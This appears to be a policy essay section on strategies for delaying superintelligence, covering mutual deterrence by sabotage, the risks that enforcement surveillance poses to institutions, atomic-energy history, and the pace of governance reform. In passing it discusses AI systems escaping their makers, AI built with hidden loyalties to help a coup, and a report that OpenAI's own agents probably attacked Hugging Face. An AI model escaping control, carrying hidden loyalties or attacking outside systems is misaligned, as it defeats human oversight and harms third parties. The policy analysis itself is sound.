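Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed the third strategy, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They named it by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with spying, move on to cyberattacks that corrupt a training run, and finally bomb the data centre. Since every state would know this, none would try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that something like this already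 describes relations between the great powers. To make it more stable, they recommend that states build data centres away from cities and make clear how they would escalate.

Deterrence requires the least of governments. Each government only has to want to survive, notice what its rival is doing, and be able to strike. Neither has to keep a promise, which makes deterrence attractive to states that regard each other's systems of government as illegitimate.

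Governance still affects how well deterrence works, and it puts the more open country at a disadvantage. American projects are easier to observe because companies advertise their plans, journalists write about them and employees talk. Suppose China would notice 90% of American bids for dominance, the United States would notice 60% of Chinese ones, and each could stop 80% of the bids it noticed. An American bid would then fail 72% of the time and a Chinese one 48%. These figures are invented, but a closed state would have the same kind of advantage whatever the exact numbers. It could narrow the gap by letting inspectors in, which would make deterrence more like an agreement.

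Deterrence also might not slow AI down. It is meant to stop a sudden bid for dominance, so both countries could keep making steady progress as long as neither crossed the other's red line. It would produce a coordinated delay only if both countries set their red lines well below superintelligence and each could tell when the other was about to cross one. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the research institute RAND, raises related doubts. Progress in AI is gradual and hard to see from outside, unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable. A state that strikes too early could also start the war it hoped to prevent.

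Alexandr Wang, one of the strategy's designers and now Meta's chief AI officer, has since asked AI researchers to change course. He wrote on 22 November 2026 that it was hard to imagine people staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are, VOA reported. Sabotage between states would not prevent that loss of control if a system escaped its makers before a rival noticed it.

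Accidents could also trigger retaliation. OpenAI took about a week to conclude that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. A government whose most important training run suddenly failed might have to decide much sooner whether the cause was a fault, a rogue system or a rival.

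## What enforcing a delay does to institutions

A delay requires someone who can stop other people's AI projects, whether rival states bargain, form coalitions or threaten each other. Courts, newspapers and legislatures may help a government enforce a delay well, but enforcement could weaken them. A state that can search laboratories, read researchers' messages and keep the results secret could use the same powers against journalists or an opposition party.

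### Permission and control

Carlsmith distinguishes deciding whether a technology may go ahead from controlling it. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft but doesn't build them, and the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines that competing companies make. An AI regulator could likewise approve or refuse a company's next system while the company kept the model. Officials might abuse that power, but governments already have it over many industries, and a company could challenge a decision in court.

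An agency that itself held the most capable AI would be much harder to correct. If its leaders became corrupt, they could use the AI against the judges and legislators who tried to remove them.

Permission and control are harder to separate between rival states, because no neutral body exists that both would trust with their technical secrets. If they shared those secrets freely, they would be close to running a single project. Alternatively, one state or coalition could impose limits on the rest without showing them anything. That would prevent leaks, but it would require overwhelming power, perhaps drawn from the kind of AI it denied to everyone else. Such power is one of Carlsmith's main worries about delay, even if the side that holds it is democratic.

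Under a complete ban, such as the one Scher and colleagues drafted, inspectors only have to check that nobody is training a forbidden model. But before development resumes, someone will have to judge whether the next model is safe, and both sides will have to accept that judgement.

### Surveillance that outlasts its purpose

Governments can count chips without watching many people. Finding forbidden research would require watching more of them, since much of it needs only a few chips and a good idea. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to catch it with high confidence would be much more frightening than monitoring chips, even if AI tools protected some privacy. A liberal state could monitor only chips and accept a shorter delay. A longer delay would require governments to watch more research, so it would probably do more damage to institutions.

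Governments may also keep emergency powers after the emergency. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and gave many of its surveillance powers an expiry date. In 2006 it made most of these permanent and extended the rest. One of the extended powers let the FBI demand business records, and the government secretly used it to collect records of a large share of Americans' phone calls. The public learned this in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an intelligence contractor, leaked a court order. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, and the power lapsed in 2020.

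The expiry date eventually gave Congress a chance to act, but for years most voters could not object to the phone programme because they didn't know about it. The same could happen with an AI delay if governments kept their enforcement orders secret, as the American government did with its order to Anthropic in June 2026.

### Civilian control of the atom

After the Second World War, American lawmakers had to decide who would control another dangerous technology, atomic energy. The army backed a bill that critics thought gave the military too much power, and many of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb campaigned against it. Congress rejected the bill, according to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a page from The President and the Bomb, a research project on presidential control of nuclear weapons.

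The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The president chose its five members with the Senate's consent, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission owned all the country's enriched uranium and plutonium, and every plant that could make enough for a bomb. It could produce weapons only with the president's express consent, which it had to obtain at least once a year.

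Under these rules, the commission kept almost the entire stockpile during Truman's presidency, because officials feared that the military might use the weapons too soon. From Eisenhower's presidency onwards, the armed forces held nearly all of the weapons but still needed the president's authority to use them, as The President and the Bomb notes.

The scientists had less success protecting open research. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, the first draft left basic science free and restricted only related technical information. Lawmakers could not find a clear line between the two, and news of Soviet atomic spying in early 1946 made them more cautious. The final law restricted nearly all information about atomic energy from the moment it existed, even if a private citizen had discovered it. People who leaked secrets to harm the United States could be executed,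 and the FBI had to investigate the loyalty of anyone who needed access. Quist says Congress has never imposed such strict controls on any other subject.

A ban on AI research would run into the same difficulty, because a method for understanding how a model works may also help someone build a better one. A cautious government would probably restrict some of the safety research that the delay was meant to allow.

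Secrecy sometimes slowed a rival. In 1940 American scientists voluntarily withheld a finding that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. But secrecy also hampered the Americans. According to Quist, strict limits on what each worker could know delayed the bomb project at least once, and allegedly almost caused an accidental chain reaction at a plant in Oak Ridge. He adds that wartime secrecy made the peacetime controls seem less strange to scientists.

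The law also made international cooperation harder. It banned exchanges with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that international safeguards were working. Britain, a partner in the wartime project, lost access to American work and tested its own bomb in 1952, though its leaders had other reasons to want one. But Congress also provided that any treaty the Senate approved would override conflicting parts of the law. An AI law could include a similar clause so that national secrecy rules would not stop a government from accepting inspection.

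### The Oppenheimer hearing

The Atomic Energy Act gave scientists a formal way to advise restraint. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, chaired the civilian advisory committee that the law created. In October 1949 the committee advised against an urgent programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Three months later Truman ordered the work to go ahead, and the committee's report stayed secret for more than twenty years.

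In December 1953 the commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. The charges concerned his past communist associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. At a closed hearing the following spring, the commission's lawyer used secret files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see. The FBI had also been listening to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. The hearing board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the commission agreed, four to one. In 2022 the US energy secretary cancelled the decision because the commission had broken its own rules. The Nuclear Museum links such investigations of scientists to the strict security amendments that Congress added to the law.

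Other government scientists learned from the hearing that unwelcome advice could end their careers. That fear would be especially harmful during a delay, when experts need to be free to say that a model is dangerous, or that it is safe and the delay should end. The Act was not the only cause, since fear of communism was widespread and Truman had ordered loyalty checks on all federal employees in 1947. Open institutions limited the damage a little, since the commission published the transcript within weeks and other scientists protested.

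The Atomic Energy Commission also shows why Carlsmith's distinction matters. It made the material for bombs, ran the bomb tests, and played down their fallout. After Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, the commission both promoted the industry and regulated its safety. A democracy did correct this design, but it took twenty years. In 1974 Congress separated the two jobs by abolishing the commission and creating a new one solely for regulation.

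### What happens without a delay

Unrestrained development could also concentrate power. MacAskill's essay for Forethought cites three ways advanced AI might help someone stage a coup: leaders could make AI systems loyal to themselves instead of to institutions, someone could hide loyalties inside a system, or a small group could have sole access to the best military and strategic abilities. He also thinks that if progress were fast enough, the company or country that controlled superintelligence could become something like a world government, because its AI would do nearly all the work in the economy.

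A delay would give governments time to buy military AI from several suppliers, let more than one branch of government oversee it, and require it to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. Carlsmith suggests that even governments that doubt AI could escape human control might support a delay, to stop a rival from seeking military supremacy.

A delay would not help everyone equally. Existing AI can help a government censor and watch its people, so an autocrat could use the time to tighten control. Democracies might waste it, as governments often do once a danger seems less urgent.

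A delay gives institutions time to adapt, but enforcing it creates powers that someone could use to take over. Which effect is larger depends heavily on how the delay is enforced. Suppose there is a 20% chance that unrestrained development lets one group seize lasting power. A delay lowers this to 12%, but enforcement adds a separate 5% chance of a takeover. The total risk is then 1 − 0.88 × 0.95, or about 16%, which is lower than without the delay. If a single dominant project enforces the delay and adds 15% instead, the total is about 25%, which is worse than no delay. The two effects balance when enforcement adds about 9%.

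These figures are invented, and Carlsmith does not try to settle whether delay would concentrate power overall. But the figures illustrate why courts and divided powers matter even to someone who cares only about the result of a delay. The same inspection system might add little risk in a country whose courts could stop its abuse, and much more in one where nobody could challenge the leader.

### Slowing down without a single winner

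MacAskill's essay for Forethought suggests several ways to slow an intelligence explosion, and they carry different risks for institutions. A country well ahead of its rivals could slow down by itself at the critical time. It could keep people involved in decisions as AI took over more of the research, and it could avoid merging its companies' computing power, since merging it would quickly give the largest training runs about three times as much.

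The lead could also rest on an agreement in which China lets the United States go first in return for a share of the benefits and a credible promise to respect its sovereignty. MacAskill thinks this would suit the United States too, because a certain 80% of a very large gain is better than an 80% chance of all of it. The expected gain is the same, so his argument requires the last fifth to matter much less than the rest, and a leader who wanted dominance might not agree that it does.

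Another option is one project that many countries run together. MacAskill thinks plans that rely on a single leader or a single project carry a strong risk of autocracy, so he prefers versions that divide power among several companies in the leading country, among democracies in a coalition, or among all countries in a global project.

He also proposes ordinary rules, such as compulsory safety tests for AI that helps to develop AI, or international limits on how many chips or power stations countries build each year. These rules are safer for institutions because nobody has to control superintelligence to enforce them. Power stations are also easy to see, so a limit on them would need little surveillance of people. But it would also affect hospitals and factories, which need electricity too.

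### Institutions with an expiry date

MacAskill, in the same Forethought essay, wants major new laws and institutions to expire unless renewed. He suggests a limit of perhaps 20 years, or one based on the amount of computation done, which would arrive sooner if AI sped up events. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued that every law should lapse after 19 years because one generation had no right to bind the next. AI makes the problem more serious, since advanced systems might be able to enforce an agreement forever.

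MacAskill's example is Intelsat, which countries created in 1964 to run the first global network of communications satellites. They began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. He says the temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. The renegotiation also reduced the voting power of the American company Comsat, which began with 61% of the votes, because the permanent agreement limited any member to 40%.

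Comsat could not use its satellites to prevent that change, but a project that controlled superintelligence might be able to ignore its expiry date. The date would therefore need other limits alongside it, such as denying the enforcement body access to the most capable models.

A body that enforces the delay should not also decide whether to renew its own powers. American national emergencies lapse after a year unless the president renews them, and presidents have little reason to give up powers that they can renew themselves. Every president since Jimmy Carter has renewed the emergency that Carter declared in November 1979 over the Iran hostage crisis, even though the hostages came home in January 1981. Carlsmith also suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies and requiring openness about what they do. A body's powers should not expire while they are still needed to enforce the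 delay, though, so the rules for renewing them have to fit the rules for ending the delay.

### Whether governance can improve in time

Some parts of governance improve very slowly. According to a summary of the World Bank's 2011 *World Development Report* by the water and sanitation organisation IRC (2011), weak or illegitimate national institutions typically take 15 to 30 years to become resilient. The Bank also estimated that a badly governed country improving at the average pace of the twenty fastest reformers would need about 20 years to reach a basic standard for its civil service, 27 for control of corruption and 41 for the rule of law.

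Reform is hard partly because it usually shifts power and wealth, so the people who would lose resist it. The World Bank observes that this happens in rich countries too. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill gives the example of voting rules. Researchers have known about better methods for decades, but he knows of no major institution that has adopted their findings to a significant degree.

A country can introduce elections much faster than it can build reliable courts or a good civil service. In June 1987 mass protests forced South Korea's military-backed government to accept direct presidential elections, which it held that December. V-Dem's score for the country rose sharply soon after. But the opposition did not win the presidency until 1997, so it took another decade to show that leaders would hand over power after losing.

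Institutions can also decline faster than they improve. V-Dem rated Hungary a democracy in 2010 and an electoral autocracy by the end of that decade. But *When Autocratization Is Reversed* (Nord and colleagues, 2025), which uses V-Dem's data, found that 52% of periods of democratic decline since 1900 turned into recoveries, as did 73% of those in the last thirty years. Trust is harder to restore. About three-quarters of Americans trusted the federal government to do what was right most of the time in 1964, but only about a third did ten years later. Trust rose briefly after the 2001 attacks but has not returned to its 1964 level.

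Forecasts for AI leave little time for slow reforms. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a late-2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The researchers' answers were unstable, since they gave a median date of 2116 when asked about automating every occupation. The survey also predates the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026. The AI Futures Project's scenario has superintelligence arriving in 2030 if nobody delays it.

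At the World Bank's pace, a badly governed country that began reforming in 2026 would reach the basic standard for its civil service in 2046, one year before the survey's median date, and the standard for the rule of law in 2067. The United States and China already have more capable governments than that, so they have less to build. But China would need courts independent of its ruling party, the United States would need more agreement between its parties, and neither change looks likely within a few years.

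Other reforms have happened within a year or two:

| Reform | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | California's law on frontier AI, from first bill to taking effect | About 1 year |
| Technical staff | Britain's AI taskforce, later its AI Safety Institute, from its launch to having about 30 technical staff | About 1 year |
| Incident reporting | The American system for reporting aviation safety problems, from a fatal crash to NASA running it | About 16 months |

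The aviation system also shows how a government can get people to report quickly. After an airliner crashed near Washington in December 1974, the Federal Aviation Administration invited pilots to report dangerous situations, but many feared the agency would punish them. NASA took over the reports in 1976 because it had no power to punish pilots. An AI reporting system could send reports to a body that cannot fine AI companies, while leaving serious breaches to the regulator.

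These quick reforms could change the bargain between states. In the earlier trust calculation, better control over developers was enough by itself to lift a government past the trust threshold. More technical staff and better reporting might achieve some of that improvement without making the country more democratic.

Someone who expects superintelligence by 2030 could reasonably object that improving governance is too slow. Work on inspection tools or a draft treaty might help more, because both would be ready if a crisis suddenly made leaders willing to act. This objection is strong against a plan that waits for trust or the rule of law to improve first, but weaker against quick reforms, which could begin before a delay and continue during it. Under Plan A, governments would have eleven years for this work between the deal and the restart. That is long enough to train inspectors and test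 a reporting system several times, but much shorter than the World Bank's estimate for building the rule of law.

Even the quick reforms depend partly on slow ones. The United States already has courts that can order a company to reinstate an engineer it dismissed for reporting a danger. China could hire technical staff and require incident reports as quickly as the United States could, but its engineers would have less reason to trust a new promise of protection, because the judges who would enforce it answer to the Communist Party.
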